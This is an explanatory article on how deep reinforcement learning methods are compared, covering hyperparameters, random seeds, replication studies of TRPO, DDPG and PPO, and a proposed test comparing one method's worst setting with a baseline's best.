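# Comparing deep reinforcement learning with tuned baselines: worst-case and best-case hyperparameter reporting

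## Reinforcement learning, hyperparameters and baselines

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to make sequences of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to make those decisions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) lists Atari games, Go and poker among the field's successes, and robotics, finance and power grids among its possible uses. Progress relies largely on comparisons in which researchers train a new method and a few older ones on the same tasks and report which earned the most reward. Each method has a dozen or more hyperparameters, which are numbers that researchers must choose before training, and choosing them well can matter as much as having a good method. The results therefore also depend on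 how thoroughly the researchers tuned each method.

### A walking robot

Gymnasium, a widely used open-source collection of practice tasks, includes, for example, *Walker2D*, a simulated two-dimensional robot with a torso and two legs, each with a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. The program that controls the robot is the *agent*, and the simulated world, with its ground, gravity and joints, is the *environment*. Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, the agent receives 17 numbers for the height and lean of the torso, the angles of the joints and the speeds of the moving parts. It returns six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each joint. The environment then gives a *reward* of 1 point for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for large torques.

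An episode ends after 1,000 steps (eight simulated seconds), or earlier if the torso drops too low, rises too high or tips by more than one radian (about 57 degrees). The *return* is the total reward over the episode. An agent that stands still for the full eight seconds gets a return of about 1,000. One that walks at two metres per second for that long gets about 3,000, and one that lunges forward at that speed and falls after one second gets about 375.

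The *policy* is the rule that turns the 17 numbers into six torques. It may always produce the same torques in the same situation, or it may assign probabilities to torques and sample from them. Training gradually changes the policy to increase its expected return. A *learning curve* plots return against the amount of experience so far. For the walker, a typical curve covers a million steps, a little over two hours of simulated walking.

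To compare methods, researchers usually reduce each learning curve to one number, and the choice of number can change which method wins. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared their new method, PPO, with two others on 49 Atari games. When they averaged the return over the whole of training, which favours fast learners, PPO won 30 games and its closest rival, ACER, won 18. When they averaged only the last 100 episodes of the same runs, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19.

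### What "deep" adds, and what a hyperparameter is

Early reinforcement learning could use a lookup table with one estimate for each combination of situation and action. This is infeasible for the walker, because even ten levels for each of its 17 observations would give a table with 10¹⁷ rows. Deep methods replace the table with a neural network, which generalises from situations encountered in training to similar new ones. The policy network that Schulman and colleagues used for the walker was small by current standards, with two hidden layers of 64 units and roughly 5,700 weights that are adjusted during training.

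A *hyperparameter* is a value that somebody fixes before training and that training leaves alone. One full assignment of values to all of a method's hyperparameters is a *setting* (many papers say "configuration"). This is the setting that Schulman and colleagues used for PPO on the walker and six other simulated robots:

| Hyperparameter | What it controls | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | How far each update moves the weights | 0.0003 |
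| Discount factor | How much a reward loses in weight for each step it lies in the future | 0.99 |
| Entropy coefficient | Size of a bonus for unpredictable actions | 0 (no bonus) |
| Network size | Capacity of the policy | 2 layers of 64 units |
| Horizon | Steps of new experience between rounds of updates | 2,048 |
| Epochs | Passes over that experience in each round | 10 |
| Minibatch size | Steps of experience that go into one update | 64 |
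| Advantage parameter (λ) | How far judgements of an action rest on rewards received rather than on predictions | 0.95 |
| Clipping range | How much one round may usefully change the odds of an action | 0.2 |

Small changes to these numbers can have large effects. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead (0.8 seconds, for the walker) counts for about 37% of an immediate one. At 0.999 it counts for 90%, and at 0.9 for almost nothing, so the agent has little reason to avoid a fall that is still a second away. The discount factor is a setting of the learning algorithm, though, and Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to running experiments, that where the task itself has no discount, the reported score should not be discounted either.

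*Reward scale* is a number that multiplies every reward before the agent learns from it. Doubling all rewards doesn't change which of two policies is better, but it does change the size of the errors the network trains on, so a learning rate that works at one scale may be far too large at another.

The number of such choices has grown. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) counted them for prominent algorithms in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*. Q-learning, from 1989, has 3: a learning rate, a discount factor and a rate of random exploration. DQN, which combines Q-learning with a neural network, has 16. Rainbow, which adds several later improvements to DQN, has 25, and Agent57, from 2020, has 34. Outside that family, PPO has 24, SAC has 22, and DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment, has 41. The real totals are higher because these counts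 leave out the shape of the network. The counts are also somewhat imprecise, because some come from tables in the original papers and others from the documentation of popular software. Five candidate values for each of PPO's 24 hyperparameters would make about 6 × 10¹⁶ settings, which is too many to try them all.

### Five algorithms

*DQN* (deep Q-network) learns to predict the return from each available action, and mostly takes the action with the highest prediction. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it from screen pixels on random samples of its stored experience. They used the same hyperparameters for all seven of their games, and made this easier by clipping every reward to −1, 0 or 1. However, a network trained on one game could not play another well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. A later version, which played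 49 games according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), added a second, slowly updated copy of the network to keep the learning target steady.

DQN needs a separate output for each possible action, so it suits a joystick better than a continuous torque. *TRPO* (trust region policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly, in a direction estimated to raise the expected return, and limits how far the policy can change in one update. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) tested it on simulated swimming, hopping and walking as well as Atari games, and reported steady improvement "with little tuning of hyperparameters".

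*PPO* (proximal policy optimization) also aims to keep updates cautious, but with simpler arithmetic. It compares the probability of each action under the new policy with its probability under the old one. Once that ratio leaves a band (0.8 to 1.2 at the clipping range above), moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. This lets PPO make several passes over the same experience without wrecking the policy. It is still a common starting point, including for training language models, where *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to improve on it.

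*DDPG* (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains two networks. The critic predicts the return that follows from a situation and an action, and the actor learns to output the action with the highest predicted return. DDPG can reuse old experience, so it learns from fewer steps than TRPO and PPO, which need fresh experience for each round of updates. It has a reputation for being hard to tune.

*SAC* (soft actor-critic) keeps the two kinds of network and the stored experience but rewards the policy for staying unpredictable as well as for scoring. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) presented it in *Soft Actor-Critic*, partly as a fix for DDPG's brittleness. In that first version, the reward scale sets the balance between the two goals. If it is too small, the policy acts almost at random, and if it is too large, the agent learns fast at first and then gets stuck because it has stopped exploring.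 Haarnoja and colleagues found that the reward scale was the only hyperparameter that needed tuning, but its best value differed from task to task.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) still gives DQN, PPO and SAC central places. Another standard topic in the book is *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot gather new experience.

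### Runs, seeds and tuning

A *run* is one complete training of one setting. Two runs of the same setting will generally end with different scores, because the network's initial weights and the experience the agent gathers both depend on chance. The walker, for example, begins each episode in a slightly random posture, and its first actions are close to random too. A *random seed* is the number that starts the random generator and so fixes these draws. Researchers repeat a setting with several seeds and average the results. Schulman and colleagues used three seeds per robot for PPO, and Haarnoja and colleagues five for SAC.

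Patterson and colleagues use an analogy from animal experiments, in which an algorithm with its hyperparameters still open is a species of rat, each setting is a subspecies, and each seed is one animal. Watching one rat in a maze is not enough to describe its subspecies, and watching more rats of that subspecies is not enough to describe the whole species. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) similarly distinguishes extra seeds, which show how much one setting's results vary by chance, from extra settings, which show how much results depend on the choice of setting.

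A *baseline* is a method that a new one is compared with, either an older learning algorithm or something that does not learn. *Tuning* is the search for good hyperparameter settings, and a fair comparison tunes both the new method and the baseline. Much tuning is informal. Adkins and colleagues observe that many published results use default values, with a few important hyperparameters, especially the learning rate, adjusted by hand. Systematic searches usually take one of three forms.

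*Grid search* lists a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. Adkins and colleagues tested five values for each of four PPO hyperparameters, for a total of 625 settings. Grid search is easy to describe and repeat, but each added hyperparameter multiplies the number of settings to test.

*Random search* draws each setting at random from the search range, the set of values allowed for each hyperparameter. It works well when only a few hyperparameters matter much, which is often the case. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of six hyperparameters and enough computation for 60 settings. A grid can try only about two values of each hyperparameter (2⁶ is already 64), so if the learning rate matters most, random search is more useful because it tries 60 learning rates instead of two. Its drawbacks are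 milder, and *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) lists some of them. The search has no natural end, so the user must decide how many settings to try, and the results are harder to interpret and reproduce than a grid's.

*Model-based search*, which includes Bayesian optimisation, uses earlier scores to predict which settings are promising and tries those next. (It is unrelated to model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a model of its environment.) It is often combined with a rule for stopping weak candidates early. In a comparison of algorithms for simulated network attacks, *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) gave each algorithm 250 trials of up to five million steps, apparently with one run per trial, and stopped a trial when it fell behind the median of earlier ones. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) used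 only 30 trials per method, but ran 20 seeds in each. Both papers used the same kind of search and gave every method an equal number of trials, but the first tested many more settings, while the second measured the performance of each one much more reliably.

### What a score belongs to

Adkins and colleagues write the score of a run as a function of the algorithm, the environment, the hyperparameter setting and the seed. Researchers tend to draw conclusions about the algorithm alone, so they have to deal with the other three factors. They typically average over seeds, pick a setting, and average over environments after rescaling the returns to make them comparable. Each step involves a choice, and picking a setting gives them the most freedom.

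An environment can also change between versions. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2D, the robot's two feet had different friction, and a bug gave the upright bonus on every step, even when the robot no longer counted as upright. Version 5 corrected both, so returns from versions 4 and 5 are scores on slightly different tasks. A good hyperparameter setting for one robot may not work well for another. In the grid search by Adkins and colleagues, the best learning rate for PPO's policy network was ten times smaller on a one-legged hopper than on the walker.

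The PPO paper shows how a single hyperparameter setting can change which method looks better. Before comparing PPO with other algorithms, Schulman and colleagues tested two ways of limiting large updates, the clipping described above and a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from the old. They ran each variant 21 times, with three seeds on each of seven robots, and rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 at ranges of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The best version of the penalty, which adapts its strength during training, scored 0.74. They concluded that clipping works better, but the penalty would have scored higher if they had tried only a clipping range of 0.3.

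## What replication studies of deep reinforcement learning found

In 2017, researchers, most of them at McGill University, tried to reproduce published scores for algorithms that other papers used as baselines, and often could not. If a baseline's score is wrong, a new method's reported advantage over it is unreliable.

### Scores that did not match

In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) tested TRPO and DDPG on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner whose episodes don't end if it falls over. Both run in MuJoCo, the physics simulator also used for the walker. Starting from default settings, the researchers changed one hyperparameter at a time to values from earlier papers and averaged five runs of each variant. They built on the same code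 as some of those papers, which removed one obvious source of disagreement.

Several common hyperparameter choices performed poorly. Two earlier papers had reported that DDPG works best when every reward is multiplied by 0.1, but Islam and colleagues got much higher returns on HalfCheetah without rescaling. A network with layers of 400 and 300 units beat the two smaller networks tested on the same task, yet two papers had published baseline scores from other sizes.

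With the best hyperparameter values combined, TRPO reached an average return of 3,576 on HalfCheetah after 500 rounds of training. The benchmark study that released the code reported 1,914, from about twice as many episodes. A new method could therefore have beaten the published baseline by 50% and still lost to TRPO with better hyperparameters. In other cases, the published result was higher than the replication. One paper reported a maximum average return of 7,490 for DDPG on HalfCheetah, but Islam and colleagues never got above 4,461, even with about four times as many episodes.

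On Hopper, most hyperparameters made less difference, and DDPG was unstable whatever the researchers tried. They suspected that Hopper's sudden falls add enough noise to make tuning difficult.

### Changing one thing at a time

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues extended the work to four policy-gradient algorithms, which improve the policy by estimating how each weight affects the return. These were TRPO, DDPG, PPO and ACKTR, a relative of TRPO that decides how far to move the policy using an approximation that takes less computation. The researchers again changed one hyperparameter at a time from a default, and ran every variant with the same five seeds.

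This design takes little compute, but it cannot find good combinations of hyperparameters. With the larger network, PPO changed the policy about 34 times as much per update as it did with the small one. Henderson and colleagues noted that the larger network might need a different learning rate or clipping range, but the experiment held both fixed. Network size and activation function strongly affected the results, and no choice was best in every case.

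Reward scale also affected results, but inconsistently. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn when the reward multiplier was below 0.01. Multipliers of 1 and 10 often worked well, but the pattern changed between robots and when the researchers added layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size. They advised tuning the reward scale whenever DDPG is used as a baseline.

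They then compared different programs written to implement the same algorithm. With the default network, the original TRPO code scored 1,939 on HalfCheetah, the version in the rllab library scored 834, and the one in OpenAI's Baselines library scored 205. On Hopper, the Baselines version scored slightly higher than the original (2,828 against 2,674), so it was not simply broken. DDPG's scores on HalfCheetah ranged from 1,573 to 4,198 across three programs. Some of the TRPO gap may come from hyperparameters, because the rllab version predicted returns with a linear function while the others used a neural network, and two of the programs had larger batches in one plotted comparison.

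The choice of robot could reverse the ranking. These are average returns over five runs, as Henderson and colleagues estimated them:

| Environment | DDPG | ACKTR | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 3,043 | 1,254 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,715 | 2,965 |
| Walker2D | 1,582 | 2,285 | 2,926 | 3,072 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 107 | 214 |

DDPG came first on HalfCheetah and last on the other three robots, while TRPO came last on HalfCheetah and first on the others. Henderson and colleagues suggested that DDPG's random exploration causes sudden failures where a robot can fall, and they called it unfair to report DDPG on HalfCheetah alone. On Swimmer, a robot that curls up and flails without swimming earns a return of about 130, more than three of the four algorithms averaged, so they recommended showing videos of the learned behaviour alongside the returns.

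The table gives 1,254 for TRPO on HalfCheetah, about six times the 205 from the Baselines code, although the researchers generally used that code and call the setting a default in both places. Some detail probably differed between the two experiments.

With five runs each, many gaps between methods could be due to chance. ACKTR's average on the walker was 44% higher than DDPG's, but a t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread inside each group, gave p = 0.33. This means that if the two methods were really equal, a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs many times to see how far the averages might move, gave a range of −81% to +112% for the true difference.

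Different tests could also give conflicting results. For PPO against TRPO on HalfCheetah, the t-test gave p = 0.067, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of scores come from the same distribution, gave p = 0.036. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, argued against using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare algorithms because it cannot show which one is better.

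Henderson and colleagues recommended that researchers tune a baseline until it at least matches its published score, and check any new implementation against the original code. They also asked researchers to run many seeds, test for significance, and fully report hyperparameters, implementation details and evaluation methods for both the baselines and the new method. In the longer term, they hoped for algorithms that adjust their own hyperparameters, so that comparisons would depend less on who did the tuning.

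### Ten runs of one setting

Islam and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, using the same hyperparameters and ten different random seeds. They split the runs at random into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Henderson and colleagues published the same result, but they described the hyperparameters as the defaults, while Islam and colleagues had called them their best tuned.

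Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so it matters how the researchers arrived at this split. Islam and colleagues wrote that they wanted to determine "whether it is possible" to get a significant difference by grouping runs at random. Neither paper reports how many splits the researchers tried.

The published split was probably one of the most lopsided of the 126 ways to divide the ten scores into two groups of five. If the scores were typical draws from a bell curve, putting the five best in one group and the five worst in the other would give a t-test p-value of about 0.003, and the published value is even smaller. A single random split would be the most lopsided one less than 1% of the time. Either the researchers were unlucky, or they looked at several splits and showed a dramatic one, which would be consistent with their stated aim. Their split of ten Hopper runs was unremarkable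 (p = 0.18).

The test is also odd. Islam and colleagues describe it as an average over the entire course of training, and the t-value and p-value they report cannot both come from one ordinary t-test. With five runs per group, t = −9.09 corresponds to p of about 0.00002. For another averaged test they report t = −0.13 and p = 0.23, but a single test would give p of about 0.9. They seem to have run a test at each point of the learning curve and then averaged the t-values and the p-values separately.

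An averaged t-value has no standard interpretation, since a lead early in training can cancel a deficit later on. The averaged p-value is easier to defend, because twice the average of several valid p-values is always a valid p-value, even when the tests are far from independent, as they are here because the points on a curve all come from the same ten runs. A result of 0.0032 would therefore stand if the researchers had fixed the split in advance. Reducing each run to one score and testing once would have been simpler.

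The experiment shows that averages of five runs can mislead badly, but not how often they do. To measure this, Colas and colleagues took 42 DDPG runs of one setting on HalfCheetah, repeatedly drew two random groups, and tested for a difference at the 5% level. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, found a difference slightly more than 5% of the time. The bootstrap did so about 10% of the time. A false alarm therefore happens roughly once in ten to twenty comparisons, which is more often than the intended 5% but much less often than the famous pair of curves suggests.

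The same three researchers followed up in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), using simulated scores and 192 runs each of SAC and TD3, an improved version of DDPG. The bootstrap still produced too many false alarms unless each group had more than about 40 runs. Rank-based tests, which many people consider safer for irregular data, also produced too many when one algorithm's scores were skewed and the other's were not.

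In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the sets of scores were compatible with a bell curve. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of PPO's runs failed, so the average score fell between two clusters of runs and was typical of neither.

Some differences between algorithms are large enough to see despite the variation between runs. On five Atari games, Tanaka and Mahmood ran DQN and its successor Rainbow 100 times each and put the scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Rainbow's near-worst runs (the 5th percentile) averaged 49, while DQN's near-best runs (the 95th) averaged 28. Both algorithms varied a lot from run to run, but the difference between them is clear without a significance test.

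In their 2017 work, Henderson and colleagues tested neither SAC nor TD3, and they split runs by seed only for TRPO and DDPG. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* incorrectly reports that they varied only the seed for five algorithms, including SAC and TD3, on six robots.

### Keeping the best runs, or running too few

Henderson and colleagues used the seed experiment to criticise the practice of training a method several times and averaging only the best few runs. Their examples were a 2016 paper on parallel training, which reported its top five runs, and the ACKTR paper, which reported its top two or top three.

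Reporting only the best runs inflates the score even if nobody intends it to. If scores follow a bell curve, the best three of ten runs average about 1.07 standard deviations above the method's true mean. The best three of twenty average about 1.47 above it, so extra runs make the estimate worse. A method scored this way would appear to beat an identical baseline comfortably if the baseline's score were the average of all its runs. Islam and colleagues also pointed out that several public codebases included tools for finding the best random seed.

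The other habit is to average every run but do fewer than five. One 2017 paper on their list used three. An average of three runs is unbiased but noisy. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation about 0.82 times that of a single run, so two equally good methods will often look clearly different. More runs do fix this problem.

Henderson and colleagues allowed one exception, when choosing a seed is explicitly part of the algorithm. An engineer who can train ten controllers and install the best one may reasonably care about the best of ten. But that method uses ten runs, so the baseline should get ten as well.

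### One algorithm, several programs

Later studies tested which implementation details affect performance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from small additions in its public code that are not part of its core idea, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, built more than 50 such choices into one program as switches and trained over 250,000 agents to see which ones mattered. Many details that researchers had regarded as mere code were, in effect, unlisted hyperparameters.

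Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, found large differences between five PPO implementations from popular libraries. They ran each one on 56 Atari games, with the same hyperparameters and five runs per game. Three implementations beat a professional human tester in half of their runs. The other two did so in fewer than 15%, probably because of serious bugs.

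Even the three good versions differed significantly in nine games. Hundal and colleagues traced part of this to the maximum episode length, which was 108,000 frames in two libraries and longer in the third. When they imposed the same cap on the third library, its average score on *Atlantis* fell from about 2.09 million to 0.85 million, and differences disappeared in three of the nine games. With 56 games and a 5% threshold, about three would differ by chance, so some of the remaining six differences may be due to chance. The gap on *Chopper Command* is too large for that explanation, since two libraries scored about 5,500 and 6,100 and the third scored 900.

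Hundal and colleagues also repeated part of Islam and colleagues' study with a different DDPG implementation. A batch size of 128 was still best on HalfCheetah, but the network with 400 and 300 units no longer beat every smaller one, and leaving rewards unscaled no longer beat scaling them. The researchers describe this as flipping two of three outcomes, though in both cases the new result was the lack of a clear winner, and five runs can easily miss a moderate difference. Still, Islam and colleagues' advice had depended partly on the code they used.

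Hundal and colleagues searched recent conference papers and other work and found 23 papers that treated different implementations of the same algorithm as interchangeable. In some of them, the researchers used one implementation in one experiment and another in the next, so part of a reported improvement could come from the change of implementation.

Shared code and seeds let others check a result only if the program gives the same result each time it runs. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identified five common sources of randomness: the graphics processor's arithmetic, the environment, the agent's random actions, the network's initial weights and the sampling of stored experience. They built a version of DQN that controlled all five, then let one vary at a time, with five runs for each, on the Atari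 game *Breakout*. Letting a single source vary could change the scores substantially. The same program could also give different results on another machine.

Repeated runs with the same seed can count as only one run when evaluating an algorithm, so different seeds are needed. In *GzDRL* (2026), a toolkit for training simulated robots, five runs with one seed produced identical networks and the same return of 18.43, which confirms that the software works as intended. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or about 7% of the mean.

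### Checklists and current practice

Machine-learning conferences responded with checklists. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) describes the reproducibility programme at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, which Joelle Pineau, one of Henderson's co-authors, helped to lead. Authors had to state whether their papers reported, among other things, the range of hyperparameters they considered, how they chose the best ones and how many runs they made.

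A checklist makes omissions visible but does not prevent them. *DyJR* (2026), which presents a reinforcement learning method for training language models, includes a completed checklist. It answers "No" to whether the paper gives all training and test details, because some side experiments lack full documentation, including the entropy coefficient. It answers "Yes" to the question about statistical significance, based on three runs per method in the main comparison and no formal test.

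In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) examined how common such gaps are in 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity tasks, such as detecting intrusions or finding software flaws. They started with about 1,600 search results and kept only papers from highly ranked venues or with more than ten citations a year, so the sample is relatively prominent. Two reviewers judged each paper separately and gave it the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

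| What the reviewers looked for | Missing | Partly there | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | 31.8% | 36.4% | 31.8% |
| Several runs, with an analysis of variance | 57.6% | 9.1% | 33.3% |
| Evidence that training had levelled off | 42.4% | 28.8% | 28.8% |

About two thirds of the papers omit some or all hyperparameters, and more than half give no sign of repeated training runs or of any check on how much results varied. To illustrate the consequences, McFadden and colleagues trained PPO to defend a simulated computer network, with 20 runs for each of four settings. Changing just the learning rate, the discount factor or the clipping range from its default led to drastically different performance after 2.5 million steps. Performance was still improving under two of the four settings at that point, so a longer experiment could have given different results.

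Cybersecurity researchers often build their own environments and use reinforcement learning as a tool, so these figures may not apply to research on the algorithms themselves, where checklists are routine and reviewers know the problem well. But researchers in other areas also use few runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, estimates that confirming a two-percentage-point gain takes about a hundred seeds per method and adds that "almost nobody" runs that many.

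The audit's reviewers asked whether a paper lists the hyperparameters of its own approach. That is a low bar for judging a comparison, because a paper could pass without reporting which values its authors tried, how many settings they tested or whether they tuned the baseline.

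## Comparing one method's worst setting with another's best run

A researcher who runs two methods, each under several settings, must choose which scores to compare. That choice determines what a win means and can change which method wins.

### Which scores to compare

Researchers often compare each method's best setting, so a win means that the new method scored higher after the tuning each method received. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents wrote explicit control rules for 13 simulated fluid-flow tasks, such as reducing drag in a turbulent channel. For each task, the researchers compared the best rule with the highest-scoring deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The rules won on eight tasks, tied on two and lost on three. Choosing the strongest baseline for each task favors the baselines, but the result still depends on how much each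 side searched, because the best of many noisy scores overstates what a method can do. In their guide to running experiments, Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting the best setting for each environment.

Researchers can also run their own method under a fixed setting and compare it with specialised or tuned rivals. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with a single setting on more than 150 tasks, and it outperformed methods designed for particular kinds of task. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the tasks differ in their types of action and observation, how much experience the agent may gather, and the size and frequency of rewards.

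A fixed setting is a handicap, since the best learning rate can differ tenfold between two simple robots. If DreamerV3 wins anyway, that supports the practical claim that someone with a new task and no time to tune could start with it and expect good results. A loss would reveal little about how well it could do after tuning. The fixed setting still contains some hidden tuning if whoever chose it looked at scores on the same tasks. This matters less for DreamerV3 than for a method tested in three or four environments, because a single setting shared by 150 tasks can hardly be fitted to any one of them.

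It also helps to check whether a "fixed" setting stayed fixed. Steckelmacher, Plisnier and colleagues (2019), in *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Off-Policy Critics*, introduced BDPI, which trains several critics and gradually moves the actor towards the actions to which they assign the highest values. They report that BDPI, with a single setting, beat PPO and ACKTR in four environments. However, the number of hidden units differed between some environments, and the environment with camera images also used a different type of layer and a different number of training passes.

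Researchers can also compare algorithms by giving each a single hyperparameter setting for all environments, as Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) do in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the results stayed similar when they repeated the whole procedure, even with few runs.

A comparison of typical settings shows what a user would get without much tuning. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran each method under the same number of settings, from a grid of three learning rates and several values of two other hyperparameters, and plotted the spread of scores. Its new method, TGM, had a higher average score than the most closely related method. SAC's scores were consistently low. PPO's best runs were strong on one of the three tasks, but its scores varied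 greatly between settings, so a table of best scores would have made it look better than most users would find it.

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested 50 random settings for each algorithm on each task, with three seeds per setting. Its plots usefully show both the spread of the 49 lower scores, as a box, and the best score, as a separate dot. Most algorithms did reasonably well under their best setting, but two new ones had a higher third quartile, which is the score that a quarter of the settings exceed.

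Comparing one's own best setting with a rival's default is misleading because the gap combines the difference between the methods with the difference in tuning, which always favours the new method. Tuning can produce a gap even when the method is the same. Islam and colleagues nearly doubled TRPO's published score on HalfCheetah by tuning it.

In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a simulated spacecraft, Patterson and colleagues found that a simple Q-learning agent looked much better than a freely available DQN whose default settings came from another environment. DQN improved greatly when they retuned it for the task. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes a published case in which one research group reported that SimPLe, a new method, beat Rainbow on a set of Atari games when training experience was limited. Another group tuned Rainbow properly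 and found it significantly stronger.

Patterson and colleagues call the underlying problem the "designer's curse". Researchers spend months learning how to tune their own method and rarely know a baseline as well. The burden of proof is also uneven, because one good setting is enough to show that a new method can solve a task, but when a baseline fails, another setting might have worked. Patterson and colleagues conclude that researchers should spend more effort on the baseline, even at the risk of giving it a small advantage.

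### Why a worst-case win is strong evidence

The most demanding option is to compare the new method's worst setting with the baseline's best. Suppose method A's lowest average return, over all the settings tried, is higher than method B's highest. For any setting *i* of A and any setting *j* of B,

A(*i*) ≥ lowest A > highest B ≥ B(*j*).

A therefore beats B whichever settings a tuner picks from the two sets, so differences in tuning within those sets cannot explain the gap.

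For example, suppose A scores 3,000, 3,400 and 3,900 on the walker under three settings, and B scores 1,200, 2,100 and 2,800. A wins all nine pairs. If the researcher adds a setting under which A scores 2,500, A's lowest score falls below B's highest and A fails the test. Adding a setting under which B scores 3,100 has the same effect. Added settings can lower A's minimum or raise B's maximum, but they cannot raise A's minimum or lower B's maximum, so they can only make the test harder to pass.

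Comparing A's worst setting with B's best gives researchers a better incentive than comparing best settings, where each extra setting for the new method can only raise its score. It also makes the claim easy to refute, because a skeptic needs only one setting of B that beats A's worst, or one reasonable setting of A that loses to B's best.

A failed test shows only that the two ranges overlap. If A's scores run from 2,700 to 5,000 and B's from 500 to 2,800, A fails although it is probably better for nearly every user. Researchers whose method fails the test can still make a claim about its typical or best settings.

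No learning method can pass this test over an unlimited range of settings, because with a learning rate of zero the policy never improves. A worst-case claim therefore applies only to particular sets of settings, which researchers should choose before seeing the results and explain why they are reasonable.

A model-based search is suitable for finding B's highest score. To find A's lowest score in the stated range, a researcher could run the same search but minimize the score. Random or grid search also works, as long as nobody stops the weak candidates early and leaves them out.

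"Best" can mean the highest average over several seeds or the highest single run. The single run is a harder standard, but it tends to rise with the number of runs, so testing B more thoroughly would make A look worse. The average is therefore better for comparing settings. Tanaka and Mahmood used similar reasoning when they compared Rainbow's near-worst runs with DQN's near-best runs, but they examined variation between seeds rather than between settings.

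### Testing every pair

The argument above concerns true averages, but researchers have only estimates from a few runs. They want to test whether A is better than B in every pair of settings, so the null hypothesis is that A is no better in at least one pair. A researcher can test each pair separately at the 5% level and accept the claim only if every pair passes. Statisticians call this an *intersection–union test*. Each test should be one-sided, because only a win for A counts.

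The researcher does not need to correct for the number of pairs. Usually, running 25 tests at the 5% level gives 25 chances of a false alarm, so researchers use a stricter threshold for each test. Here, a false alarm happens only if all 25 pairs pass. If the claim is false, A is no better than B in at least one pair, and that pair passes by luck at most 5% of the time. The full set of pairs cannot pass more often than that one pair does, so the error rate of the whole test is also at most 5%.

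This covers only pairs of settings within one claim. A researcher who runs the test in ten environments and reports the ones where A passed is making several claims and needs to correct for ten tests.

However, the test often misses real differences. Suppose A is truly better in every pair, and five of the pairs, which share no runs, each have an 80% chance of passing. The chance that all five pass is only about 33%. More runs per setting help, especially for the settings closest to the boundary.

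Testing method A's setting with the lowest average against method B's setting with the highest average is not always enough to show that A is better across all settings. Another pair of settings may have a larger gap but much noisier scores, so researchers should test every pair.

Random search adds another source of uncertainty, because the worst setting in a sample is rarely the worst in the range. If 26% of the settings in A's range score below some level, the chance that ten random draws all miss them is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. Ten draws therefore give 95% confidence only that about 74% of the settings in the range score at least as well as the worst one drawn. Raising that share to 95% takes 59 draws, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

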